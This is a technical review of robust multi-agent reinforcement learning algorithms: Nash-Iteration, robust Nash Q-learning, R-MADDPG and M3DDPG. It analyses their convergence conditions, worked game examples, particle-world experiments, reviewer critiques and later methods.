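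Roch and Wang prove convergence only if the one-shot equilibria that the algorithm selects meet one of two conditions. The first is that every agent gets its highest possible payoff at the selected equilibrium, as can happen when the agents share a goal. The second is that the equilibrium is a saddle point, which they define as a point where no agent gains by deviating. Any Nash equilibrium fits that definition, but their proof also requires that each agent do no worse when the others deviate. Few games in which the agents' interests partly conflict meet either condition in every state and every round.

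Even then, irreducibility does not guarantee that the algorithm stops. Suppose a game alternates between two states, with a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and the players have no choices. The average reward is 0.5. The algorithm's values go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). It never stops because each round raises one state's value and leaves the other unchanged. Averaging each update with the previous values fixes this example. The values become (0.5, 0) and then (0.75, 0.25), so both rise by 0.25 in the second round, which is half the average reward.

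A second algorithm, robust TD descent, adjusts the policies and values to reduce a smoothed version of an error measure that is zero exactly at a robust equilibrium. It does not need to find an equilibrium of a one-shot game in every state. The proof shows only that it reaches a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the smoothed error, which may not be an equilibrium. In 30 random games with two players, two states and two actions each, the average Nash gap fell towards zero over 600 rounds.

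Roch and Wang tested Nash-Iteration in a game with 20 states and 5 actions. Five of the states were prosperous, with rewards averaging 2, and the other fifteen were deprived, with rewards averaging −2. Moves within a group were five times as likely as moves between groups, so an action with a high immediate reward could leave the players stuck among the deprived states. They compared the algorithm with discounted versions, using discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. The discounted policies gave player 1 a lower worst-case average reward, and the difference shrank as the discount factor approached one.

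That result is unsurprising, since only one of the methods was designed to maximise average reward. Player 1's reward is also a poor measure of success in a game with several equilibria, because a higher reward may just mean that the algorithm reached one that favours player 1. The Nash gap would have been a better measure.

Roch and Wang also prove that the discounted method can replace the average-reward one. If $D$ bounds how much the starting state can change an agent's total reward, a discount factor of about $1-\delta/D$ keeps the error in the average reward to the order of $\delta$. With $D=10$ and $\delta=0.1$, the discount factor is about 0.99. A planner who can solve the discounted game may therefore not need a separate algorithm for average rewards, although value iteration slows down as the discount factor approaches one. When the opponents' policies are fixed, reducing the error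 to a tenth of its initial size takes about 22 rounds at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 230 at 0.99.

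## Robust Q-learning from experience

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, which agents in an unfamiliar environment rarely have. In Q-learning, the agents learn from experience instead. They act, see which state follows, and adjust their estimates a little after each step. Zhang and colleagues adapted Q-learning to Markov games with uncertain rewards. Their algorithm is tabular, meaning it stores a separate number for each situation instead of fitting a function. It assumes the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown, so only the rewards vary within an uncertainty set.

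### A Q-function that includes nature's reward

An ordinary Q-function depends on the state and the joint action. The robust version has a third argument, the reward $r$ that nature selects for agent $i$:

$$\bar Q_i^*(s,\mathbf a,r)=r+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\sum_{\mathbf a'}\pi^*(\mathbf a'\mid s')\,\bar Q_i^*\big(s',\mathbf a',\underline r_i(s',\mathbf a')\big).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the robust equilibrium and $\underline r_i(s',\mathbf a')$ is the reward that nature selects against agent $i$ at that equilibrium. The inner sum is therefore the robust value of the next state. In the risky/safe game with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted future value is 45. Playing safe together has a robust Q-value of 50 if nature selects a reward of 5, and 52 if it selects 7.

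The third argument, $r$, is not really necessary because the future value does not depend on it. A program could store only the future value for each state and joint action, and add any reward afterwards. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a separate entry for each reward, which makes the table infinite if a reward can take any value in a range.

### One cycle of learning

The algorithm repeats these steps:

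1. The agents observe the current state $s$.
2. They treat their current estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game in that state, called the stage game, and solve it. The solution consists of a policy for each agent and nature's rewards against each agent.
3. Each agent draws an action from its policy. Nature's reward for the resulting joint action becomes the agent's reward $r$.
4. The agents observe the next state $s'$ and solve its stage game in the same way.
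5. They update every agent's estimate for the state and joint action they have just left.

The update in step 5 is

$$\bar Q_i(s,\mathbf a,r)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q_i(s,\mathbf a,r)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{\mathbf a'}\pi(\mathbf a'\mid s')\,\bar Q_i\big(s',\mathbf a',\underline r_i(s',\mathbf a')\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ and $\underline r_i$ now come from the stage game in $s'$. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the old estimate moves towards the target in brackets. The target is nature's reward plus the discounted equilibrium value of the state that actually followed. It contains no transition probabilities, because likelier states turn up more often and so count for more in the running average.

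The rewards in this cycle come from the uncertainty set rather than the environment, so the agents learn only about transitions from experience. More experience does not reduce the uncertainty about the rewards.

Suppose the agents in the risky/safe game estimate that playing safe together is worth 20. The table gives their other estimates, and all the estimates are for worst-case rewards. Safe is the better action whatever the partner does, so both agents play safe, and nature selects a reward of 5. The game has only one state, so the next state's value is also 20. The target is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, and with a step size of 0.5 the new estimate is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 23 = 21.5.

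| | Both risky | Alone risky | Alone safe | Both safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the update | 19 | 18 | 21 | 20 |
| Estimate after the update | 19 | 18 | 21 | 21.5 |
| Correct value | 49 | 48 | 51 | 50 |

Each further update moves the estimate 5% of the remaining distance to 50, so it comes within 1 of the correct value after 67 updates. The other three entries do not change because the agents never play those actions.

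That does no harm here, but it could with different starting estimates. If the estimate for both risky had started at 30, playing risky together would also have been an equilibrium of the stage game. Agents that selected it would have kept playing risky, and their estimate would have approached 40. They would never have discovered that switching to safe is worth 6 + 0.9 × 40 = 42. The agents therefore have to try actions outside their current equilibrium.

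### When the estimates converge

The algorithm is a robust version of Nash Q-learning, which Hu and Wellman (2003) describe in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Nash Q-learning has the same cycle without nature, and the agents receive their rewards from the environment. Hu and Wellman published the first version of its convergence proof in 1998. In 2000, *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to one of the proof's lemmas and proposed stronger assumptions. Zhang and colleagues based their assumptions on the corrected 2003 version.

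Their proof, in the paper's supplement, covers two agents and makes three assumptions. First, the agents visit every state and joint action infinitely often. Second, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which lets the agents correct any initial error while random fluctuations die out. Third, the equilibrium of every stage game that arises during learning is either a global optimum, where both agents get their highest possible payoff, or a saddle point, where neither agent does worse if the other departs from it. Roch and Wang need the same condition for Nash-Iteration.

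Nash Q-learning needs the same two properties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that learning can diverge if the agents select different equilibria. The properties rule out sudden jumps in equilibrium payoffs, which can keep value iteration from converging. At a global optimum, an agent's payoff is a maximum over all joint policies, and at a saddle point it behaves like the value of a zero-sum game. In both cases, it cannot change by more than the largest change in any payoff entry, as a contraction requires.

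As printed, the robust conditions are stricter than those for Nash Q-learning because they also cover every reward nature could choose. At a global optimum, the agents must earn at least as much under the worst rewards as any policies would earn under any rewards, which is possible only if reward errors make no difference at the equilibrium. But the contraction argument still works if the conditions hold for worst-case payoffs alone, so testing that weaker version is fairer.

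Even the weaker version fails easily. Before the update in the table, the stage game's equilibrium was a saddle point, because each agent expected 20 and would have expected 21 if its partner had switched to risky. After the update, each agent expects 21.5 and would get only 21 if its partner switched to risky. The equilibrium is no longer a saddle point, but it is now a global optimum because 21.5 is the highest entry. The proof requires the same property to hold throughout, so it does not cover this run, although the estimate for playing safe together still converges.

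Most games don't meet the convergence conditions for Nash Q-learning, which require a global optimum in every state or a saddle point in every state. If the payoffs in a stage game with two agents and two actions each were independent random numbers, the game would have a global optimum, an entry where both agents get their highest payoff, a quarter of the time. It would have a saddle point one time in nine. In a game with ten such states, the chance that every state has a global optimum is about one in a million. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that nobody can check the conditions in advance, and that in effect they restrict Nash Q-learning to cooperative and zero-sum games.

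Robustness also rules out much of the zero-sum case, because the robust equilibrium may not be a saddle point. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. If the stake is uncertain by 0.5 when both show heads, player 1 plans for a gain of 0.5 in that case and player 2 for a loss of 1.5. In the robust equilibrium, player 1 shows heads with probability 4/9 and has an expected payoff of −1/7. That payoff falls to −1/3 if player 2 switches to always showing heads, so the equilibrium is not a saddle point. It would still be a saddle point if every error were the same size, but then the agents would not need a robust method.

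The clearest remaining case is a team whose members share one reward and one uncertainty set. If the members also start from the same estimates, their Q-tables stay identical, and each stage game has a global optimum that they can agree to select.

The conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash Q-learning in two grid games whose stage games violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the first game, which had a single equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed in the second, which had three. This suggests that multiple equilibria are the more serious problem in practice, though two small games are weak evidence. The robust version has no comparable test because Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on their actor-critic method.

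Even correct Q-values may not be enough to find the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán cites Zinkevich and colleagues, who in 2005 constructed pairs of games with identical Q-functions but different stationary equilibria. An agent that is indifferent between two actions has the same Q-value for both, so its Q-values do not determine how often it should choose each one. The other agents' incentives may depend on those frequencies. The result also applies to robust Q-learning, since ordinary games are a special case of robust ones.

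### What each agent must know and compute

An agent cannot solve a stage game from its own estimates alone, so it has to maintain every agent's Q-values. With five actions per agent and 100 states, that means about 1.6 million entries for five agents and nearly 10 billion for ten, even without a separate entry for each reward.

To update those entries, each agent also needs to know the other agents' uncertainty sets. This fits poorly with the original motivating example, in which self-driving cars don't know one another's rewards perfectly. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper noted that most multi-agent methods make no assumptions about other agents' rewards, and considered protection against errors in an agent's own reward the useful addition. The tabular algorithm provides that protection but requires more information about the other agents than many ordinary methods do.

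The agents must also solve a general-sum game at every step, which can be hard even when they know all the payoffs, and they must all select the same solution. Value iteration has this problem too, but Q-learning may need many more steps, because each step updates only one joint action in one state.

Finally, the general theory leaves the designer to choose the uncertainty set before learning starts. A set that is too small may offer no protection, and one that is too large reduces the agents' reward without any benefit. The algorithm cannot detect either problem. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for a mathematical description of the uncertainty.

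### Newer methods

Zhang and colleagues left open how to prove convergence in general-sum games without restrictive assumptions. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given such a proof for robust Nash equilibria with uncertain rewards, but several papers deal with parts of the problem.

One approach changes the equilibrium that the agents look for. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, study two-player games in which each player guards against small changes in its opponent's policy and in the transitions. Each player also pays a penalty that keeps its policy somewhat random. If these effects are strong enough, each stage game has exactly one equilibrium, and its policies change gradually with the payoffs:

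$$\|\pi-\pi'\|_2\ \le\ \frac{2\big(\sqrt{|A_1|}+\sqrt{|A_2|}\big)}{\mu}\,\max|R-R'|.$$

$R$ and $R'$ are two sets of payoffs, $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are their equilibria, and $\mu$ measures the combined strength of the caution and the randomness. This removes both the choice between equilibria and the sudden jumps. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that Q-learning then converges if the discount factor is below a limit that depends on $\mu$.

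These conditions do not depend on the payoffs, unlike those for Nash Q-learning, so a designer can check them before training. But the result is not a Nash equilibrium, and agents that care about the distant future need a larger $\mu$, which moves them further from a Nash equilibrium. The method assumes known rewards, but if reward errors are independent, agents could run the same algorithm on their lowest rewards.

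A fixed number of steps also makes convergence easier. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses ordinary Nash Q-learning in games that end after a fixed time. The estimates for the last step settle first, then those for the step before, so the proof does not need a contraction. It requires that small errors in a stage game's payoffs cause only small errors in the value of the selected equilibrium. The risky/safe game meets this condition with full errors, but may not meet it at 0.6 of the full error, where the equilibrium payoff can jump.

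Uncertain transitions, unlike uncertain rewards, make it hard to estimate the worst-case value from one next state at a time. Suppose two next states, worth 0 and 1, are equally likely, and an adversary can shift up to half of the probability. In the worst case, all of the probability moves to the bad state, so the value is 0. A learner that sees one next state at a time would calculate 0 after the bad state and 0.5 after the good one, for an average of 0.25. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) uses this example to show that no calculation from a single next state is correct on average for every transition distribution. Wang's algorithm, which is for games with known rewards, instead draws a batch of next states from a simulator. It looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, and each player learns from its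 own payoffs, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute a Nash equilibrium or store a table of joint actions.

The largest tasks so far are cooperative. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) train neural networks that give each agent its own Q-function and combine these into a Q-function for the team. In the simplest version, the team's Q-value is the sum of the agents' Q-values, so each agent can choose its own best action without solving a game. Qu and colleagues show that if each agent plans for a different worst case, the actions they choose separately may no longer be best for the team. They therefore use one worst-case model for the whole team, whereas a robust Markov game has a separate worst case for each agent.

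Their methods outperformed non-robust versions when conditions differed from training, in a simulation of heating and cooling in buildings and in the computer game StarCraft II. The uncertainty is again in the transitions. For one type of uncertainty set, their update multiplies the next state's value by an extra factor of $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the size of the uncertainty. This is ordinary Q-learning with a lower discount factor, so a non-robust method with a well-chosen discount factor would be an important baseline for this set.

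## Policy gradients with nature as an extra agent

Tabular Q-learning needs a table entry for every joint action and has to solve a game at every step, which limits it to small problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a second algorithm, R-MADDPG, which extends multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) by training nature as an extra agent. It replaces the tables with neural networks that all improve in small steps, so it never has to compute an equilibrium.

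### Actors, critics and MADDPG

A policy gradient method describes each agent's policy by adjustable parameters $\theta_i$, such as the weights of a neural network, and changes them in the direction that raises the agent's return:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid s)\;Q_i^\pi(s,\mathbf a)\big].$$

The gradient of the logarithm is the change in parameters that makes action $a_i$ more likely, and the Q-value weights that change. Actions with high Q-values therefore become more common. The Q-function is unknown, so actor-critic learning pairs the policy network, called the actor, with a second network, called the critic, that estimates the Q-function from experience.

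Learning with policy gradients is harder when several agents learn at once. Each agent's policy keeps changing, so an action that works well early in training may work badly later. The gradient estimates also become noisier. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple coordination game in which each added agent halves the chance that a gradient estimate from a single sample points in the right direction.

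MADDPG gives each agent a critic that takes all the agents' actions as input. For a given state and joint action, the next state doesn't depend on anyone's policy, so experience from earlier policies stays useful. The agents need the critics only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Because every agent has a separate critic, the agents' rewards can differ or conflict.

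Actions in MADDPG are continuous, like the force that a robot applies. The actor $\mu_i$ outputs a single action instead of a list of probabilities, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i=\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(s,\mathbf a)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big],$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. The second factor gives the effect on the Q-value of shifting the action slightly, and the first gives the change in parameters that produces such a shift.

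The critic learns from a replay buffer of past steps. For each step, it adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate $Q_i(s,\mathbf a)$ and the target $r_i+\gamma Q_i'(s',\mathbf a')$. Here $Q_i'$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, and $\mathbf a'$ contains the actions that the agents' policies would choose in the next state $s'$. Noise in the reward $r_i$ therefore makes the target noisy too.

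### Separate gradients for agents and nature

R-MADDPG replaces the reward in the target with the output of another network. Each agent $i$ faces its own nature network, with parameters $\theta_{0,i}$, which assigns a reward $\nu_i(s,\mathbf a)$ to each state and joint action. The agent's return is then

$$J_i=\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\nu_i(s,\mathbf a),$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. The agent tries to raise this return and nature tries to lower it.

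The agent's gradient is the ordinary one, with a robust Q-function calculated from nature's rewards. Nature's gradient is simpler:

$$\nabla_{\theta_{0,i}}J_i=\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta_{0,i}}\nu_i(s,\mathbf a).$$

Nature's policy gradient contains no Q-function because nature's choice affects only the immediate reward, not later states. An agent's action affects both, so the agent has to judge it by its whole future return. In the formula for the return, neither $\rho_\pi$ nor $\pi$ depends on nature's parameters, so only $\nu_i$ contributes to the derivative. For example, if nature lowers the reward for crossing a junction by 1 and the agents' policies stay the same, a car's return falls by the discounted number of times it crosses, but its route doesn't change.

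Zhang and colleagues also derive a gradient for uncertain transitions. Unlike the gradient for uncertain rewards, it includes the value of the next state, because different transitions lead to different states.

Lowering any reward that the agent sometimes receives lowers its return, so nature's gradient always favors smaller outputs. Without a limit, nature would keep lowering them. In the theory, the uncertainty set provides this limit, but a neural network can output any number, so the training procedure has to enforce it.

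### The training loop

At each step of training, R-MADDPG does the following:

1. Each agent acts, the environment moves to its next state, and each agent receives an uncertain reward $\bar r_i$. The replay buffer stores the result.
2. For each agent, the algorithm draws a batch of past steps from the buffer.
3. It moves the agent's critic towards the target $\nu_i(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\bar Q_i'(s',\mathbf a')$.
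4. It moves the agent's actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
5. It changes the nature network to lower its outputs while keeping them close to the observed rewards.

The method uses the observed reward directly only in the last step. The critic and the actor learn from nature's rewards instead.

The theoretical version of the algorithm has two step sizes, $\alpha_t$ for the critics and $\beta_t$ for the agents and nature. Both shrink over time under the same conditions as the step sizes in robust Q-learning. The ratio $\beta_t/\alpha_t$ also goes to zero, for example with $\alpha_t=t^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_t=1/t$. The critics therefore learn fast enough to evaluate roughly the current policies before those policies change much. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that R-MADDPG reaches a robust equilibrium. When a reviewer asked for such a guarantee, they replied that MADDPG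 has none either.

To keep nature's outputs near the observed rewards, the last step adds a squared-error loss. For a batch of $S$ steps, nature minimises

$$\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}\Big[\nu_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)+\eta\,\big(\nu_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)-\bar r_{i,t}\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term rewards nature for low outputs, and the second penalises outputs far from the observed reward. The weight $\eta$ sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues found that weights of 0.001 or 0.01 were too small to keep nature inside the uncertainty set, and that values from 0.1 to 1 generally worked, depending on the task. (Their pseudocode divides only the first term by the batch size, and it adds nature's gradient where the main text subtracts it. The sign must be a misprint, since nature is supposed to minimise.)

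### The squared-error loss turns nature into a reward estimator

Completing the square shows what this loss makes nature learn:

$$\nu+\eta(\nu-\bar r)^2=\eta\Big(\nu-\big(\bar r-\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\big)\Big)^2+\text{terms without }\nu.$$

Minimising the loss is therefore ordinary least-squares regression with the observed reward minus $1/(2\eta)$ as the target. A sufficiently flexible network learns the average observed reward for each state and joint action, minus this constant. The constant is 0.5 when $\eta$ is 1, 5 when it is 0.1, and 500 when it is 0.001, which fits the finding that very small values of $\eta$ failed. Dividing only the first term by the batch size would make the constant smaller, but it would still be the same for every state and joint action.

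Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best, just as errors of equal size do not. So the algorithm, as written, appears to train its agents on an estimate of the average reward rather than the worst-case reward. This is an inference from the printed loss, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe nature this way.

The risky/safe game shows the difference. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 and the agents observe rewards scattered symmetrically around the nominal ones, within the ranges given earlier.

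| Outcome for the agent | Average reward | Worst case | Nature's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risky | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Alone risky | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Alone safe | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Both safe | 6 | 5 | 5 |

With nature's outputs as rewards, risky is still better whatever the partner does, so both agents would play risky, whereas in the robust equilibrium both play safe. Nature finds the true worst case only where the largest possible error equals $1/(2\eta)$, which is 1 here. To find it everywhere, the weight $\eta$ on the squared error would have to be $1/(2c)$ for an error of up to $c$, which is 1/12 when both play risky and 1/2 when both play safe. A designer who knows the ranges could also drop the squared error and stop nature's outputs at the bottom of each range.

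### M3DDPG protects against changed opponents

The closest earlier method guards against a different danger. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, observed that agents trained with MADDPG can do much worse when their opponents switch to new strategies. Their algorithm, M3DDPG, trains each agent as if all the others were acting against it. The critic's target becomes

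$$r_i+\gamma\min_{\mathbf a'_{-i}}Q_i'(s',a_i',\mathbf a'_{-i}).$$

Finding this minimum exactly is too expensive when actions are continuous. M3DDPG instead starts from each other agent's current action and takes one small step in the direction that lowers the Q-value fastest:

$$a_j^\star=a_j-\alpha_j\,\frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{a_j}Q_i(s,\mathbf a).$$

The method is plain MADDPG when $\alpha_j=0$. Larger steps protect the agent more but make training harder, and Li and colleagues chose among 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They acknowledge that a single step explores only actions near the current ones, so an opponent with a very different strategy may still defeat the agent.

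Here, finding the worst case does require a Q-function, because other agents' actions affect the next state. But the Q-function's training target still contains the observed reward $r_i$, so M3DDPG has no more protection against reward noise than MADDPG. If it failed under such noise, that would not be evidence against worst-case planning in general.

To test their agents against a worst-case opponent, Li and colleagues froze the trained agents and trained a new opponent from scratch, using the negative of the agents' reward as its reward. M3DDPG agents earned more than MADDPG agents against such opponents in all four environments. Zhang and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for R-MADDPG, which would be to freeze the agents and let an adversary choose the rewards.

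### The particle-world experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared R-MADDPG with MADDPG in four environments adapted from Lowe and colleagues' work, in which simple agents move around a two-dimensional plane with landmarks. Zhang's team replaced each true reward with a random draw from a truncated normal distribution centred on it. The noise level $\lambda$ sets the spread. At the reviewers' suggestion, they added M3DDPG to two of the comparisons, although it was not designed for uncertain rewards.

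Training took 100,000 episodes in cooperative navigation and predator-prey, and 50,000 in the other two environments. The cooperative navigation results are averages over five training runs. For the other three environments, Zhang and colleagues trained each side five times and played every version of one side against every version of the other, for 25 pairings. In keep-away, each pairing lasted 1,000 episodes.

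The clearest result in R-MADDPG's favour comes from cooperative navigation, a team task with no opponents in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. An episode succeeds if the agents cover all three landmarks. Without noise, all three methods reached a success rate of almost 1. As the noise increased, up to level 9, MADDPG and M3DDPG had difficulty learning to cover the landmarks, while R-MADDPG kept a much higher success rate and its agents ended episodes closer to the landmarks.

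Keep-away has one agent and one adversary. The agent knows which landmark is the target and tries to occupy it. The adversary has to infer the target from the agent's movements and push the agent away. The table gives the average number of steps per episode for which each kind of agent occupied the target against an R-MADDPG adversary, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Noise level | MADDPG agent | M3DDPG agent | R-MADDPG agent |
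|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.76 ± 1.48 | 16.68 ± 1.49 | 5.22 ± 2.61 |
| 1 | 6.21 ± 2.78 | 9.53 ± 2.94 | 10.02 ± 3.06 |
| 2 | 3.62 ± 2.25 | 4.17 ± 2.23 | 7.27 ± 2.78 |
| 3 | 1.32 ± 1.36 | 1.38 ± 1.44 | 5.26 ± 2.61 |

At noise level 3, the R-MADDPG agent held the target about four times as long as the MADDPG agent, but without noise it held the target less than a third as long. R-MADDPG's interval is separate from the others only in the noise-free row. At level 3, its interval runs from 2.65 to 7.87 and slightly overlaps MADDPG's, which extends up to 2.68.

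Two averages can differ even when their intervals overlap. If the averages at each level are independent, the gap of 3.94 steps at level 3 has a margin of error of about 2.9, so it is probably not due to chance. The gap of 3.81 steps at level 1 has a margin of about 4.1, so it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues told reviewers that t-tests on this experiment gave p-values below 0.01. However, the 25 pairings reuse the same five agents and five adversaries. If the calculation treated them as 25 independent results, the true margins are wider.

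The adversary's results are less clear. Against an R-MADDPG agent at level 3, the R-MADDPG adversary occupied the target for 3.73 steps, compared with 1.94 for MADDPG and 1.61 for M3DDPG. Without noise, M3DDPG did best at 9.95 steps, compared with 7.21 for R-MADDPG. The intervals overlap in both cases.

Physical deception has two cooperating agents and an adversary that doesn't know which landmark is the target. The agents need to reach the target but also spread out so that the adversary can't tell where it is. The next table shows how often each side occupied the target at the end of an episode when the adversary used R-MADDPG.

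| Noise level | MADDPG agents | Their adversary | R-MADDPG agents | Their adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 47% | 83% | 48% |
| 1 | 76% | 52% | 77% | 55% |
| 2 | 68% | 53% | 86% | 72% |
| 3 | 61% | 50% | 73% | 57% |

Zhang and colleagues point to the higher success rate of the R-MADDPG agents, which also stayed closer to the other landmark when there was noise. But the adversary also found the target more often against these agents. At level 2, the agents' success rate was 18 percentage points higher than with MADDPG, and the adversary's was 19 points higher. The agents lose reward when the adversary gets close to the target, so it isn't clear that they did better overall. The published results for this experiment have no confidence intervals.

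In the predator-prey task, three slow predators chase one faster prey around two obstacles. At noise level 3, R-MADDPG predators touched a MADDPG prey 4.64 times per episode, compared with 3.20 for MADDPG predators. R-MADDPG was also slightly better as the prey, as MADDPG predators touched it only 2.78 times. Even without noise, R-MADDPG predators made more touches than MADDPG predators, 3.40 to 2.31. The intervals range from about ±1.1 to ±2.0 and all overlap one another, so these data are weak evidence for any ranking.

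### The reviewers' objections

The four NeurIPS reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper disagreed about its merits. One thought the environments were too simple to show that the method works and asked for harder ones with several kinds of uncertainty. The published version uses the same four environments.

Another reviewer objected that R-MADDPG did notably worse than the baselines when there was no noise. Someone entering a new environment doesn't know how noisy its rewards are, and real noise may be too small for the method to help. Zhang and colleagues replied that nature still has to approximate the reward when the reward is certain, which introduces errors that MADDPG avoids. They recommended running both algorithms and comparing them, which works if the noise averages to zero but not if the reward will be different at deployment.

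The same reviewer noted that the submitted results were averages of five runs with no error bars, and raised the paper's score after Zhang and colleagues added confidence intervals. Another reviewer pointed out that robust Markov games don't require a probability distribution, yet the experiments drew rewards from one without explanation.

Another reviewer found it unclear how nature learns and asked for an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component to measure its effect. The reviewer suggested training the agents on the lowest reward in the allowed range and testing them under the original uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues replied that they had started this experiment but that training was taking much longer to converge, and they promised to add it, but neither the published paper nor its supplement contains it. They also described the squared-error loss as a heuristic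 for regularising nature's output.

The reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper reached no consensus, according to the meta-review. The meta-reviewer called it borderline and wanted a more extensive and accurate evaluation, but recommended acceptance because the remaining problems seemed fixable.

### What the experiments test

Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not test the gap between simulation and reality that motivated their paper. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning*, point out that rewards matter only during training. A trained agent acts on its observations and doesn't need a reward. Zhang and colleagues score the trained policies mainly by steps on target, landmarks covered and touches, which measure success at the original task. The results therefore show how well agents learn from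 noisy rewards, but not how well a policy does under a changed reward.

The noise also has the same range for every state and joint action, because the formula uses a single $\lambda$. The supplement's descriptions of the environments include no variation in this range. If all episodes have the same length, errors of equal size leave the robust equilibria the same as the nominal ones. Any advantage of R-MADDPG must then come from how it learns rather than from the equilibrium it aims for.

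The most likely explanation is that nature smooths the reward signal. In MADDPG, each stored reward enters the critic's target with its full noise. In R-MADDPG, the nature network first learns to predict the reward, which averages the noise over many similar steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the average of 100 comparable observations has a standard error of about 0.3. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the squared-error loss. For predator-prey without noise, Zhang and colleagues similarly conjecture that R-MADDPG behaves like MADDPG because nature fits the reward function well.

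The explanation is incomplete because MADDPG's critic also averages over many samples, so smoothing the reward first should improve speed and stability more than the final result. It also doesn't account for keep-away, where the R-MADDPG agent occupied the target for 5.22 steps without noise and 10.02 steps at noise level 1. A reward estimator should do best without noise, and the approximation errors that Zhang and colleagues blame should also be present at level 1. Poor training runs or an unsuitable $\eta$ might be responsible, but the published results don't show which.

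A simple control would be to train MADDPG with a separate network that predicts the reward by ordinary regression, without the term that pushes its outputs down. If this version matched R-MADDPG, worst-case planning would have contributed nothing to the results. A test of worst-case planning itself would need errors that differ between actions, as in the risky/safe game, and would have to score the trained policies under the least favourable rewards. Roch and Wang ran a similar test for uncertain transitions, where robust Nash-Iteration earned more reward than the non-robust version when both were evaluated against a worst-case adversary throughout training.

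### Replications and successors

Agrawal and colleagues, who used R-MADDPG as their starting point, came closest to a replication. They truncated the noise at twice its standard deviation parameter. In cooperative navigation, unmodified R-MADDPG learned successfully at a noise level of 9 and failed at 10, which supports the finding that the method can learn from very noisy rewards. But they did not compare it with plain MADDPG, so their experiments don't show whether the nature agent was responsible for this robustness.

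In Agrawal and colleagues' keep-away test, the method still learned at a noise level of 40, whereas in the original experiment the agent's time on the target had already fallen by half between levels 1 and 3. But the two tests are not equivalent. Agrawal and colleagues added noise only to the agent's rewards, not the adversary's, and counted an episode as a success if the agent reached the target within 100 steps, which is much easier than staying on it.

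No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the original comparison. The plans to apply R-MADDPG to racing cars don't seem to have led to published results either, although a US patent on the method, *Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), lists multi-car racing as an example use.

The baseline, MADDPG, is also dated. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, although its centralised critic remains common. Researchers still compare new methods with MADDPG on predator-prey, as in *MAGIC* (2026). It is not known whether adding nature as an agent would improve a stronger baseline under reward noise.

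Other work suggests that reward noise is not always as damaging as it was for MADDPG. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), single agents often learned well even from much less accurate reward models. The effect depended on the task, and the simulated robot Swimmer was more sensitive than Hopper or HalfCheetah. *MASTARS* (2026), which generates extra training data and labels it with predicted rewards, found a similar result in multi-agent particle worlds. When the experimenters randomly changed each predicted reward by up to a set fraction, the average score declined gradually to 37.43, still above the 30.56 that agents reached without the extra data. The original data kept their correct rewards, so this is a milder test than adding noise to every reward.

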